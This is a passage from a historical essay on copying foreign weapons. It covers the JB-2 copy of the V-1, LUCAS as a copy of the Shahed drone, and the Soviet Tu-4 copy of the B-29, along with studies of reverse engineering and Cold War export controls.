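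*machine gun* (2009), an online history, describes the T24 as a complete failure and says that someone "forgot" that the American cartridge was about 6 mm longer than the German one. That is roughly the difference between the empty cases, while the loaded rounds differ by about 3 mm. In either gun, the bolt has to travel back far enough for the empty case to drop out and the next round to move into its path. The Germans had sized the bolt's travel and the openings in the housing for their own cartridge, so those dimensions were wrong for the T24.

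Saginaw had the manufacturing skill. It was already making American machine guns in quantity, and in 1943 an Army officer praised it for cutting the cost of each gun to less than a quarter of the original estimate, according to Michigan Tech. It is therefore hard to believe that nobody there knew the length of an American round. Perhaps the engineers thought the German gun had more room to spare than it did. They could have measured the room, but they could not tell from the specimen how much of it the gun needed to run reliably. West Germany later put the MG 42 back into production for a new NATO cartridge, but that cartridge was shorter than the original German one.

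### What companies learn from their rivals' products

Companies routinely take rivals' products apart, so their experience is a useful check on the military cases. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) reported a Yale survey in which 650 research executives from 130 American industries rated ways of learning about a competitor's new technology. On a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), reverse engineering averaged 4.83 for products and 4.07 for processes.

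The other six methods had much smaller gaps. A company's own research scored 5.00 for products and 4.76 for processes, and licensing scored 4.62 and 4.58. Reverse engineering was the second-best way to learn about a product, but for a process it only tied for third with reading publications and attending technical meetings. A company can keep customers out of its factory but has to hand over its product, and the executives also thought secrecy protected processes (4.31) better than products (3.57).

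The scores are opinions, and Levin and colleagues acknowledged that two executives could see the same situation and choose different numbers. Still, the gap between products and processes is far too big to be sampling error. A bigger problem in applying the scores to a foreign copier is that the executives were describing rivals in their own industry, who had similar machines and suppliers. A state with a weaker industrial base would presumably learn less from the same product, especially about how to make it.

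The executives evidently learned something about processes from finished products, since taking a product apart scored 4.07, about the middle of the scale. They also thought a rival's process only slightly harder to duplicate than its product. Both results count against the view that process knowledge exists only in people's heads. Hiring a rival's research staff scored 4.02 for processes, no better than taking its product apart, perhaps because research staff are not the people who know how the production line runs. In 43 of the 130 industries, however, hiring scored 5.1 and was the best method.

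### Controlling know-how instead of products

If an object shows its design more readily than how it was made, a government that wants to slow a rival should worry more about exporting factories and training than products. A Pentagon advisory panel argued this in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. At the time, American officials reviewed sales to communist countries one by one and spent much of their time on product specifications and buyers' promises about how they would use the goods.

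Four groups of specialists studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. All four concluded that "the detail of how to do things" mattered most. They also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. In every industry, turnkey factories (which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run), licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked at the top, while selling a product without operating and maintenance data ranked near the bottom. The panel found that reverse engineering was rarely an effective way to discover current design and manufacturing methods.

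The panel therefore wanted tight controls on detailed design and manufacturing instruction, on products that came with extensive technical support, and on what it called keystone equipment, such as the one special machine that completes a production line. Officials could judge other products by what a buyer could do with them. Bucy and his colleagues pointed out that a country can't take back know-how once it has released it, and that the recipient can build on it.

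One reason for caution is that the panel and its working groups included executives from General Electric, McDonnell Douglas, Intel and other firms that stood to gain from easier product sales. But officials from the Defense Department and the CIA also took part, and the panel wanted to restrict licences and factory sales that some companies were eager to make. The members based the ranking on their own judgement and described it as arbitrary.

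The Defense Science Board also made a stronger claim about reverse engineering than the Yale survey supports, because its claim covered design as well as manufacturing. The word "current" may explain the difference. By the time a rival has copied a fast-changing product such as a computer chip, its maker is using newer technology. This delay gives much less protection when the product is a simple weapon that will still be useful in twenty years.

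Know-how is also harder to police than goods, because engineers, students and consultants carry it across borders in their heads. The panel admitted that some allied governments had legal power to control products but not technical data, and that violations by Americans working abroad were hard to discover. It wanted a short list of controlled goods. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (1982), the Reagan administration was by then proposing a longer list of critical technologies and hoped to persuade universities to give Soviet researchers less access. The same briefing listed complete industrial processes for microelectronics among Soviet acquisitions, which supports the panel's view of what was worth protecting but not its hope that export licences would work.

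Another objection to export controls in general is their cost. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies warned that foreign customers saw the United States as an unreliable supplier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel also cited evidence in favour of the controls from Defense Department studies, which estimated that access to the forbidden technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an additional $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. The department had an interest in a large figure because it was defending the controls.

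The Bucy panel's priorities still look sensible for jet engines and chips, where the hard part is manufacturing. They help little with finished weapons, which a buyer can fire without learning how they were made. The panel accepted that governments should keep controlling products of direct military importance.

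## Copying a simple weapon: the V-1 flying bomb and the Shahed drone

In the summer of 1944, American engineers copied the V-1, a German jet-powered flying bomb, in a few weeks, but they needed most of a year to learn how to launch it reliably. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried just under a ton of explosive, and Germany began firing it at London on the night of 12 June. Hartley Rowe, an American engineer advising General Eisenhower in London, watched V-1s fly just over the roof of his house for two weeks and then urged Washington to build its own. He considered it a job for "a clever sheet metal worker and not an airplane designer" (Quigg, 2014, *JB-2*).

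About 2,500 pounds of parts, salvaged from V-1s that had come down without exploding, left Britain on 12 July and reached Wright Field, Ohio, the next night. The Army Air Forces told the staff there to build 13 copies, called JB-2s. They finished the first within three weeks, according to Werrell (1985) in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, but Quigg describes only a replica of the engine, which contained some German components and first ran on 1 August. The scientist who escorted the parts had also brought plans for building a duplicate, so the engineers did not have to work from wreckage alone. No JB-2 flew until 12 October, three months after the parts arrived.

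### Why the V-1 suited American factories

The V-1's engine, a pulsejet, was little more than a steel tube with spring-loaded shutters at the front. Air pushed the shutters open and mixed with ordinary petrol in the tube. The mixture exploded, which forced the shutters closed and drove the exhaust out of the back. The pressure inside then dropped, air pushed the shutters open again, and the cycle repeated 47 times a second. A single spark plug started the engine, which then ran without it. The engine had no compressor or turbine, so copying it required none of the blade-casting skill that other jet engines demand.

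The explosions shook the engine hard enough to damage it, but a V-1 flew only once, for about half an hour. A copier could therefore guess at tolerances with much less risk, because a part that would wear out in two hours was good enough. The body was mostly cheap sheet steel and used little of the aluminium that aircraft makers needed.

Before the end of July, the Army Air Forces ordered 1,000 JB-2s. Republic Aviation won the airframe contract, but it was busy building fighters and passed most of the work to Willys-Overland, the jeep manufacturer. Ford made the engines, Jack and Heintz the controls, and Alloy Products the compressed-air tanks. Willys-Overland boasted that its production line was running 60 days after it received the contract. By early April 1945 the Army Air Forces had received 437 missiles. The Soviet engineers who built the Tu-4 had a harder task, because the B-29 they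 were copying was one of the most complicated machines of the war.

American engineers could also draw on their own experience when copying the V-1, because they had been trying to build flying bombs since 1915. The Kettering Bug of 1918 took off from a cart on a track and, like the V-1, used a small propeller to count off the distance to its target. Quigg traces the V-1's gyroscopic autopilot back to a system that the American inventor Elmer Sperry had developed in 1915. The Americans mainly lacked a cheap jet engine that worked, and they could learn how to make one from the salvaged parts.

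### Launching it

The pulsejet was too weak to get the missile off the ground. German crews used a catapult to accelerate the V-1 up a long ramp to about 200 miles an hour, fast enough for the engine to take over. The catapult ran on gas from a reaction between hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate salt. It stayed at the launch site in France, so no part of it was in the wreckage that reached Ohio.

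The Allies knew what the launch sites looked like. Early in 1944, workers at Eglin Field in Florida spent twelve days building replicas from aerial photographs and French Resistance reports so that American crews could practise bombing them. But according to Quigg, the Allies did not find out what powered the ramps until they captured one in September. By then the Army Air Forces had ordered solid-fuel rockets from Monsanto and launching carts from Northrop. American industry could not have supplied enough of the chemicals used in the German ramps anyway.

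In the American system, the missile sat on a cart with four or five rockets behind it. The rockets drove the cart along a ramp up to 500 feet long, and the cart was supposed to fall away as the missile took off. On 17 November 1944, two rockets exploded during the run, a fastening broke, and the cart shot out from under the missile. Four days later, a cart failed to let go, swung beneath the climbing missile and knocked its tail off. In December, the crew piled sand at the end of the track to save the carts for reuse. The next cart hit the sand and bounced into its missile. In January, two missiles burned on the ramp.

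The record improved quickly after that. The table divides the launches into periods. Its totals for early December and June come from Werrell, and those for the dates in between come from Quigg.

| Period | Launches | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to 3 December 1944 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 December to mid-January 1945 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Mid-January to early April | 47 | 38 | 81% |
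| Early April to June | 93 | 81 | 87% |
| Whole period | 164 | 128 | 78% |

The historians Werrell and Quigg may have counted successes differently. They disagree even about the first launch, which Werrell calls a failure, while Quigg reports that the missile flew for 42 seconds and satisfied the testers. But the improvement is too large for a difference in counting to explain.

The Germans had gone through much the same thing. By the end of July 1943, seven months after their first ground launch, only 28 of their 68 ground launches had succeeded. The Americans succeeded in 47 of their first 71 attempts, presumably because their missile already worked and they had to debug only the new launcher, while the Germans had to debug both. Even with a proven missile, the Americans had 24 failures while developing their own launcher.

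The Americans eventually had a better launcher than the German original. By 1945 they could fire a JB-2 from a trailer-mounted ramp about 40 or 50 feet long, while the Germans depended on long fixed ramps that Allied bombers could find. An American copy of the German catapult might have worked sooner, but it would probably have had the same weakness.

Each new launch method brought its own failures. In March and April 1945, bomber crews dropped ten JB-2s from a B-17. Four flew properly, but five had engine-starting problems. The US Navy, which called its version the Loon, first fired one from a submarine in February 1947. It crashed after about 6,000 yards, and the Navy did not succeed until its fifth attempt, in March. By then the Army had been launching JB-2s for more than two years. The Navy kept using the Loon for tests until 1950, when a later American missile replaced it.

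### An accurate copy of an inaccurate missile

A V-1 held a compass course until its small propeller had turned a set number of times, and then dived. It could not correct for wind or for a slight error in its heading. The JB-2, the American copy, used the same method and, in American tests, missed by an average of more than eight miles at a range of 127 miles. Werrell notes that the Germans had similar results, which was a good sign that the Americans had copied the missile properly. But with errors that large, the JB-2 could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city.

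Some missiles did much worse. In June 1945 one flew over Panama City, Florida, and came down forty miles from the range. Another turned around over the Gulf of Mexico, and a chase plane shot it down four miles short of Fort Walton Beach.

The Army Air Forces tried to fix this by adding equipment. Technicians put a radar beacon in the missile so that a ground station could follow it for about 100 miles, and an operator sent steering corrections by radio. In February 1945 one observer predicted that the system would bring the missile within 1,000 yards of a target 100 miles away. But in the first results the average miss was about 6 miles at a range of 80 miles, and nearly twice that at 127 miles, so the radio corrections had not helped.

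Part of the trouble was the test range at Eglin, where the missiles fell into the sea and nobody could measure exactly where they had landed or recover the parts that had failed. The Army Air Forces therefore began a second set of tests over the Utah desert. Between September 1945 and January 1946, radio-controlled missiles there landed within half a mile to a mile and a half of the marker, at ranges of up to 85 miles. Werrell gives a post-war average miss of a quarter of a mile at 100 miles. Either figure was a large improvement, and it came from the Americans' own radar and radio control, which the V-1 lacked.

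### Why the Army did not build 75,000

General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, ordered another 75,000 JB-2s on 14 January 1945, when the missile was still inaccurate and more than half the test launches had failed. He wanted to be able to fire 100 a day by September and 500 a day by January 1946. The day after his order, the missile received the same production priority as the B-29.

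The order lasted about two weeks. Planners told the Army Air Forces that the programme would cost $1.5 billion and take up a quarter of the Allied shipping that supplied the war in Europe. An earlier report had warned that it would cut production of field artillery by 25 percent and of bombs by 17 percent. A V-1 weighed nearly 4,900 pounds at launch, so supplying 500 similar missiles a day would have meant shipping more than 1,200 tons, not counting the rockets and carts. Planners considered building the missiles in Europe, but factories there could not handle the work and would have needed American raw materials.

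Despite that effort, each missile would have delivered only one 1,870-pound warhead. A B-17 usually carried more than twice that weight of bombs much farther, and could normally return for another load. Carl Spaatz, the senior American airman in Europe, saw some use for the JB-2 in bad weather, when his bombers struggled, but only if it did not reduce his supply of bombs.

The War Department decided against mass production in late January, and a study in February recommended a much smaller programme of 10,000 missiles. Production stopped in September 1945, after Japan's surrender. The factories had delivered about 1,385, by Werrell's count, and nobody had fired one in combat. American industry could evidently have made many more. But a country that can copy a weapon may still have better uses for the steel and the ships, so an assessment of a rival's copy should consider what the rival would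 have to give up to make it in quantity.

### Northrop's own flying bomb

On 1 July 1944, less than two weeks before the V-1 parts arrived, the Army Air Forces had started work on a flying bomb of American design. Northrop designed the JB-1, a small flying wing with two jet engines, to carry two 2,000-pound bombs 200 miles. On its first powered launch, on 7 December, it climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed 400 yards from the ramp. Quigg reports that the engineers blamed the steep climb on the angle at which they had set the control surfaces. Each engine also gave about half the thrust Northrop had expected.

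Northrop then replaced both engines with a single pulsejet from the JB-2 programme, and the missile became the JB-10. Of its ten flights, two were partial successes and the rest failed, and none went farther than 26 miles. Each JB-10 cost about $55,425, compared with $8,620 for a JB-2. Werrell attributes this to Northrop building the missile to aircraft standards. The JB-1's construction supports his explanation, since 270 screws held each wing panel.

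The comparison is unusually close because the same service tested both missiles on the same range in the same months. It suggests that copying kept the Americans from overbuilding. The Germans had already worked out how crude a flying bomb could be and still work, while Northrop, working on its own design, came up with a missile far more elaborate than the job required.

But the prices exaggerate the gap. The JB-10 carried 3,650 pounds of warheads, nearly twice as much as a JB-2, so it cost six times as much per missile but only a little over three times as much per pound of warhead. Northrop also built only a few, while other companies built JB-2s by the hundred, which would have lowered the cost of each one. Northrop had also chosen a harder design, since a flying wing is difficult to keep stable. A simpler American design might have done much better.

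The flight records don't prove that copying was more reliable either. The JB-10 had two partial successes in ten launches, which is close to the JB-2's record after the same number. The Army Air Forces still had a good reason to drop the JB-10 and continue with the JB-2. Germany had already fired thousands of V-1s at England, so the Army knew that its copy could work once the launching problems were solved, but it had no such assurance about the JB-10.

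### LUCAS and the Shahed-136

Eighty years later, the United States again copied an enemy's cheap flying bomb. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia builds its own version and has used it heavily against Ukraine. The American drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), comes from SpektreWorks, an Arizona company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented it at the Pentagon in July 2025 (DroneXL, 2025).

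Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that the LUCAS drone began with a captured Shahed. *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral* (Altman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Americans "pulled the guts out" and sent it home to rebuild. SOFX's *CENTCOM Deploys First One Way Drone Squadron to Middle East* adds that the Shahed was damaged when captured a few years earlier, and that several American companies worked on it. Neither account gives an exact date for the capture, so it is uncertain how long the copying took. It probably took much longer than the JB-2's three months, although the Shahed is not much harder to copy. In 1944 V-1s were falling on Eisenhower's staff, and the Pentagon had no such reason to hurry over the Shahed.

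Once the United States began to hurry, the LUCAS drone went from public demonstration to operational use in seven months, according to the Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard Innovation Accelerates Timeline for Combat Attack System* (2026). U.S. Central Command announced its first LUCAS squadron on 3 December 2025, in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*. The squadron first used the drone in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes of the war with Iran, according to Simkins's *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026).

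LUCAS has the same triangular wing and rounded nose as the Shahed, and news reports usually call it a clone or, as in Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026), a near-copy. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks it is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136, a Shahed-like target drone that SpektreWorks makes for air-defence crews to practise against. The FLM 136 is 3 metres long, has a 215cc piston engine and weighs at most 81.5 kilograms, compared with about 200 kilograms for a Shahed-136. If Parsch is right, the Americans copied the shape and the general idea but built a much smaller aircraft with their own engine, whereas Wright Field had tried to reproduce the V-1 almost part for part.

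The electronics are American as well. Some LUCAS drones carry a satellite link that lets an operator control them from beyond the horizon. In December 2025 an American official said that the drones could coordinate with one another for swarm attacks. That claim may have been premature. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had only just chosen a company to add such software, with a demonstration planned for the autumn.

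Above all, the designers kept the low price. A spokesman for Central Command put it at about $35,000 in December 2025. According to FlightGlobal, a Pentagon fact sheet of March 2026 gave a price of $10,000 to $55,000 and a range of 804 kilometres. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs more than $2 million, though it carries a much larger warhead and is harder to shoot down. Russia's almost nightly attacks on Ukraine were already showing the Pentagon that cheap drones were useful. The captured Shahed was probably more valuable for making a realistic target, which should resemble the real drone as closely as possible.

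LUCAS's combat performance is hard to judge. Cooper called it indispensable, but a commander in the middle of a war is bound to praise his own weapons. When Altman asked what it had hit, Cooper replied only "Good ones," which doesn't show how many drones reached their targets.

In March 2026, eight months after LUCAS was unveiled, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the drones were not yet in full-rate production and that the stock was "in the dozens", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*. The Army Air Forces of 1945 had received more than 400 JB-2s in about the same time from the first contracts. The Pentagon had not placed a wartime order for LUCAS. The design did not hold production back, because the U.S. Army describes it as one that several manufacturers can build in large quantities, like the Liberty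 cargo ships of the Second World War.

By the middle of March, the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce the drone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). In November, a California company called Machina won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots could build the drones at remote locations, according to Altman's *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026). If that works, some of the process knowledge will be in the robots' software, which an army can copy and send to another site far more easily than it can move skilled workers.

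LUCAS drones are also being lost. Altman and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman* that a fisherman hauled in a drone of the same family in September 2026, and that Eglin, the base that once lost JB-2s over the same coast, admitted losing one. A video from the war appears to show another in Iraq, largely intact, with its satellite link hanging from a cable. Iranian engineers would learn little from the airframe, which is based on their own. The link would interest them more, but they would need access to the satellites to use a copy.

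## Copying a complex weapon: the B-29 bomber and the Soviet Tu-4

The Soviet Union took almost two years, from June 1945 to May 1947, to fly a copy of the American B-29 bomber, and another ten months to produce one that its air force would accept. American engineers, by comparison, had flown their copy of the V-1 three months after the salvaged parts reached Ohio. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew worked in pressurised compartments, aimed the guns by remote control and used radar to bomb through cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project.

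The Soviet Union had only a few dozen heavy bombers, most of them unreliable, and the United States refused its request for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American scheme for supplying allies. Four B-29s reached Soviet territory in 1944 anyway. On 29 July Captain Howard Jarrell landed one called Ramp Tramp near Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. In August another crew baled out and their aircraft crashed. Two more landed safely in November. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the crews, later let them leave quietly through Iran, and kept the aircraft.

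### From the landings to the first regiments

Soviet naval pilots began flying the B-29s in January 1945, and their commander sent Moscow an enthusiastic report. *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), a history of the Russian aircraft industry based on state archives, dates the decision to copy the bomber to 6 June 1945. The government gave the job to Andrei Tupolev's design bureau. The aviation ministry issued detailed orders two weeks later, which is probably why Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* dates the programme from 22 June.

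The ministry ordered the first aircraft to be ready for tests in June 1946. But the Kazan factory building it received the drawings only that April, according to the website Nuclear Companion, and rolled out the first bomber on 28 February 1947. It flew on 19 May, eleven months late. Popular accounts usually credit Tupolev with meeting a two-year deadline, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the first batch left the factory on schedule. Stalin may have relaxed the original date, but the ministry's order is better evidence than these accounts of what he first expected.

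The aircraft that flew in May 1947 was a prototype. Its engines were good for only 25 hours, and much of its equipment was missing. The air force accepted its first bomber, by then renamed the Tu-4, on 31 March 1948. Another 59 that had not passed inspection were standing on the factory airfield.

Deliveries then rose quickly. Nuclear Companion takes the figures in the table from the aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich, who found them in the Russian State Archive of the Economy.

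| Year | Kazan | Kuibyshev | Moscow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 17 | – | – | 17 |
| 1949 | 120 | 41 | – | 161 |
| 1950 | 177 | 108 | 27 | 312 |
| 1951 | 191 | 150 | 80 | 421 |
| 1952 | 150 | 166 | 52 | 368 |
| 1953 | – | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 655 | 481 | 160 | 1,296 |

Many histories say that 847 Tu-4s were built, with production ending in 1952. The archive figure is more convincing, because it is broken down by factory and year and because Засыпкин and colleagues arrive at almost the same number, 1,295. The lower figure may be the size of the fleet at one moment, since Smithsonian magazine puts the fleet at 845 during the Korean War. The Federation of American Scientists page *Tu-4 BULL* reports a Western estimate from the time of at most about 1,300 in service by 1954, which is closer to the archive figure than the total in many later histories.

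Foreign observers first saw the copy on 3 August 1947, when three of the bombers flew past at an air display near Moscow. The observers assumed these were the three intact B-29s that had disappeared into the Soviet Union. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, an airliner called the Tu-70 with the same wings and tail but a new fuselage, and they had to accept that the Soviet Union had copied the bomber. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* explains that Tupolev's bureau had built the Tu-70 by joining its own fuselage to the original wings and tail of the B-29 it had taken apart.

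The observers' reasoning was still sound, because three B-29s could supply only three sets of wings and four sets had flown past. But the Soviet air force did not accept its first Tu-4 for another eight months and had accepted only 17 by the end of 1948. The display was therefore not evidence of a working bomber force, which was still well over a year away.

### Three aircraft and hundreds of factories

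Tupolev's engineers dismantled one of the intact B-29s, the General H. H. Arnold Special. They grounded another, the Ding Hao!, and kept it whole as a reference. Pilots kept flying the third, Ramp Tramp, to measure its performance and train crews. The engineers also took parts from the wreck of the fourth. With three intact aircraft, they could send a pump to a distant factory and still check the Ding Hao! to see where its pipes ran.

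Work on the Arnold Special began in July 1945, in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield that could hold it. The team had orders to dismantle it in the reverse of Boeing's assembly sequence. They marked the position of the wiring and hydraulic pipes. Then they weighed, measured, photographed, numbered and described each part, and assigned it to the people who would reproduce it.

Accounts of the Tu-4 usually cite 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings, although some retellings give 105,000 as the number of drawings. Smithsonian magazine and CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reports on the same research, both give the smaller number of drawings. That number is plausible because one drawing can serve for all identical parts. About a thousand draughtsmen made the drawings. If they took the nine months between the start of dismantling and the delivery of drawings to Kazan, each finished about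 one drawing a week on average.

According to Smithsonian magazine, the programme involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations. Засыпкин and colleagues count more than 500 factories and institutes. The sources may differ in how many of the smaller suppliers they include.

Tupolev had no direct power over most of these organisations, so he asked the government to make one senior official in each ministry responsible for its parts. An official whose parts were late or badly made had to explain the failure to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Stalin's secret police. A dispatcher filled in four cards for every part on order. Two floors of Tupolev's offices held a display of the main components, with telephone lines to the factories making them.

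The Kazan factory had to work out for itself how to build the aircraft, because Boeing's jigs and templates were in Kansas. It dropped its other work, set up three new workshops, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 more. It also sent 106 people to Moscow to develop drawings and production methods with Tupolev's designers. At the peak, 675 engineers worked on methods and tooling.

Much of what is known about life inside the programme comes from Leonid Kerber, Tupolev's specialist in radio and navigation instruments. His memoir circulated in the underground press in the early 1970s, and Smithsonian magazine relies on it heavily. Kerber knew the work at first hand, but he admired Tupolev and wrote more than twenty years later. He is a good witness to what the engineers feared and argued about, but the archives are more reliable for dates and quantities.

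### Aluminium, plastics and tyres

The standard skin of the B-29 was aluminium sheet 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick. Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses and could not switch to American ones. Even a small change in thickness mattered, because the load at which a thin flat panel buckles under compression rises with the cube of its thickness. A 1.5-millimetre panel would be 5.5% lighter than the original but buckle under a load about 16% smaller. A 1.8-millimetre panel would be 13% heavier and buckle under a load about 46% larger. Engineers therefore had to work out how strong each part needed to be before they could choose its thickness.

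According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet engineers used skin between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, and parts of the aircraft became stronger than the original. The 0.8-millimetre sheet can hardly have been a substitute for 1/16-inch sheet, because a panel half as thick would buckle under about an eighth of the load. Boeing had presumably also used thinner sheet in places.

Sources disagree about whether Tupolev converted the aircraft to metric units. Smithsonian magazine reports that he decided against it early on because it would take too long, but the same article later calls the use of the metric system a major concession by Stalin. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that every drawing was converted to metric. The sources may disagree partly because "convert" can mean changing either the units or the part itself. Writing 1/16 inch as 1.5875 millimetres on a drawing leaves the part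 unchanged, whereas making it from 1.6-millimetre sheet changes it slightly. The engineers did change the thickness of the skin, because they had to use the sheet that Soviet mills produced. They could have kept the American dimensions for parts that machinists cut to size, and perhaps they did.

New materials caused more trouble than new sizes. The ministry told its materials institute to study everything in the B-29's structure and order whatever Soviet factories did not yet make. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were particularly hard to reproduce. Electrical and chemical plants had to learn to make thin wire with reliable insulation, and engineers had to find a way to rivet the pressurised cabins so they would not leak.

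At first the Soviet Union hoped to solve some of these problems by buying parts and materials from the United States. Засыпкин and colleagues describe a shopping list that included radars, propellers, wheels, starters, bearings, spark plugs, 60 types of instrument, 26 metallic materials and 24 non-metallic ones, among them 300 tonnes of rubber. The full list is a good guide to what Soviet industry could not yet make, or could not make soon enough. But relations between the two countries were getting worse and the Americans set terms that the Soviet Union could not meet, so Soviet factories had to make the items themselves.

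The tyres may have been an exception. Soviet industry could not make them large enough, and Smithsonian magazine reports that agents bought some on the war-surplus market in the West. Those would have equipped the first bombers, but tyres wear out, and a fleet of more than a thousand aircraft must eventually have needed Soviet-made ones. The attempt to buy parts also revealed the programme. A German newspaper reported in November 1946 that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29, but most aviation experts dismissed the story. According to Ingenium, many were speechless when they heard that the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

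### The guns

A B-29 gunner sat at a sight in a transparent blister, whereas on most bombers of the time he would have sat behind his gun. Electrical links turned the guns in a turret elsewhere on the aircraft to point where he was looking, and General Electric's analogue computers did the aiming calculations. Any gunner could take over any turret he could properly aim. The system did not need large openings for the guns, so Boeing could keep the cabins pressurised.

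Western observers thought the Soviet Union could not copy the B-29's fire-control system, and Tupolev himself was surprised when the engineer I. I. Toropov succeeded. Toropov's team had to do more than reproduce the circuits, because the Tu-4 carried 23-millimetre cannon in place of the B-29's half-inch machine guns. The cannon shells flew at a different speed from the machine-gun bullets and needed a different allowance for the target's movement. An exact copy of the American computer would have made the Soviet guns miss, so somebody must have understood the calculation well enough to change it.

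The rest of the electrical equipment was a bigger obstacle than any single system. Засыпкин and colleagues report that the B-29's instruments and other equipment took 20 times as much labour to make as those of the Pe-8, the Soviet Union's own four-engined bomber. They say this equipment was the main reason the programme fell behind, even though it had priority over almost everything else.

### The engine

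Soviet engineers did not copy the B-29's engine, the Wright R-3350, because they had their own nearly ready. Soviet factories had been building a smaller, nine-cylinder Wright engine under licence since the 1930s, and Arkadi Shvetsov's design bureau had spent years developing it into an 18-cylinder engine powerful enough for a heavy bomber. The first attempt, in 1938, failed with cracked connecting rods and burnt exhaust valves. A later version, the M-71, passed its official tests in 1942, but no factory had room to build it during the war. The Tu-4's engine, the ASh-73TK, came from the same line and gave about 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the American engine.

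Shvetsov's bureau copied parts it lacked from the B-29, including the turbochargers, which compress the thin air at high altitude so that the engine keeps its power. FAS reports that the engine also kept heat-resistant bearings and the American magneto, which supplies the spark.

The R-3350 would have been a poor engine to copy exactly. It often overheated and caught fire, and Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned online history, gives the service life of early ones as only 15 hours. The first ASh-73s lasted 25 hours. Engineers spent much of the year after the Tu-4's first flight raising that to 200, and in later production they strengthened the crankshaft, connecting rods and pistons. Copying the R-3350 would have required similar work on an engine they knew less well.

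### How exact the copy was

The ministry's order required the bomber to match the B-29 in every detail except for the engines, the guns, the batteries, the short-wave radio and the device that identifies friendly aircraft. An American identification device would have been useless on a Soviet bomber. For the radio, the order called for a newer American model than the one in the B-29. Smithsonian magazine presents the engines and guns as later concessions, and it may have looked that way to engineers who had to get each one approved. But the order shows that officials had decided what not to copy before anyone had taken the Arnold Special apart.

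For everything else, Stalin had a good technical reason to insist on an exact copy. If one supplier makes a pump slightly larger, its bracket has to move, and then so does the pipe behind it, which another factory may be making. With hundreds of factories working at once, each such change could have delayed several others. A supplier that matched the American part could assume it would fit the neighbouring parts without consulting the factories that made them. Some suppliers lobbied to use their own products, a few of which were better than the American ones, but Tupolev usually made them copy the sample.

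Tupolev also had reason to be afraid. Stalin had jailed him in the late 1930s on an absurd charge of helping the Germans design a fighter, and anyone with a grudge could tell the police that a change to the design was sabotage. Kerber recalled that the engineers even had to get a general's permission to use Soviet parachutes.

The best-known stories about the Tu-4 stem from the team's fear of being accused of ignoring Stalin's instructions. According to Smithsonian magazine, Tupolev's team copied a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint, but a rumour that they also reproduced flak damage in the wings was an exaggeration. Kerber told the magazine's author in 1991 that the stories were partly true but that Westerners had missed the point. Copying a patch took almost no effort and protected the team from that charge, while Tupolev changed more important things,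 including the skin, the wiring and the hydraulic pressure.

The Tu-4 weighed only about 1% more than the B-29. That is impressive, because a factory that is unsure of its metal tends to make each part a little thicker, and the excess adds up over 100,000 parts. A mindless copy would probably have been too heavy. The Tu-4 weighed about 35 tonnes empty, so an extra 5% would have added nearly 1.8 tonnes, more than half of the three-tonne bomb load it could carry for 5,400 kilometres.

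### Early faults

The first Tu-4s were dangerous. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control, de-icing systems failed and the landing gear often stuck. One test pilot, Rafael Kapreylan, landed safely on one main wheel leg after the other failed to extend. Another, A. G. Vasil'chenko, ordered his crew to bale out when an engine caught fire. Nine of the eleven had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the aircraft. On a flight to Moscow, hot air poured into the cabin and nobody could turn it off, so Kerber and everyone else aboard arrived soaked in sweat.

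Some of these faults resembled the B-29's own. American crews had suffered engine fires and propeller trouble from the start, and they sometimes carried spare engines on long trips. CBS News reported that Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, joked to an American audience in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones". Most of the Soviet engine was the engineers' own work, so the fires don't show that they copied the fault. The two engines had a common ancestor and did the same job, which may be enough to explain the similarity. It is hard to tell from the surviving accounts whether the landing gear faults came from the design or from Soviet workmanship.

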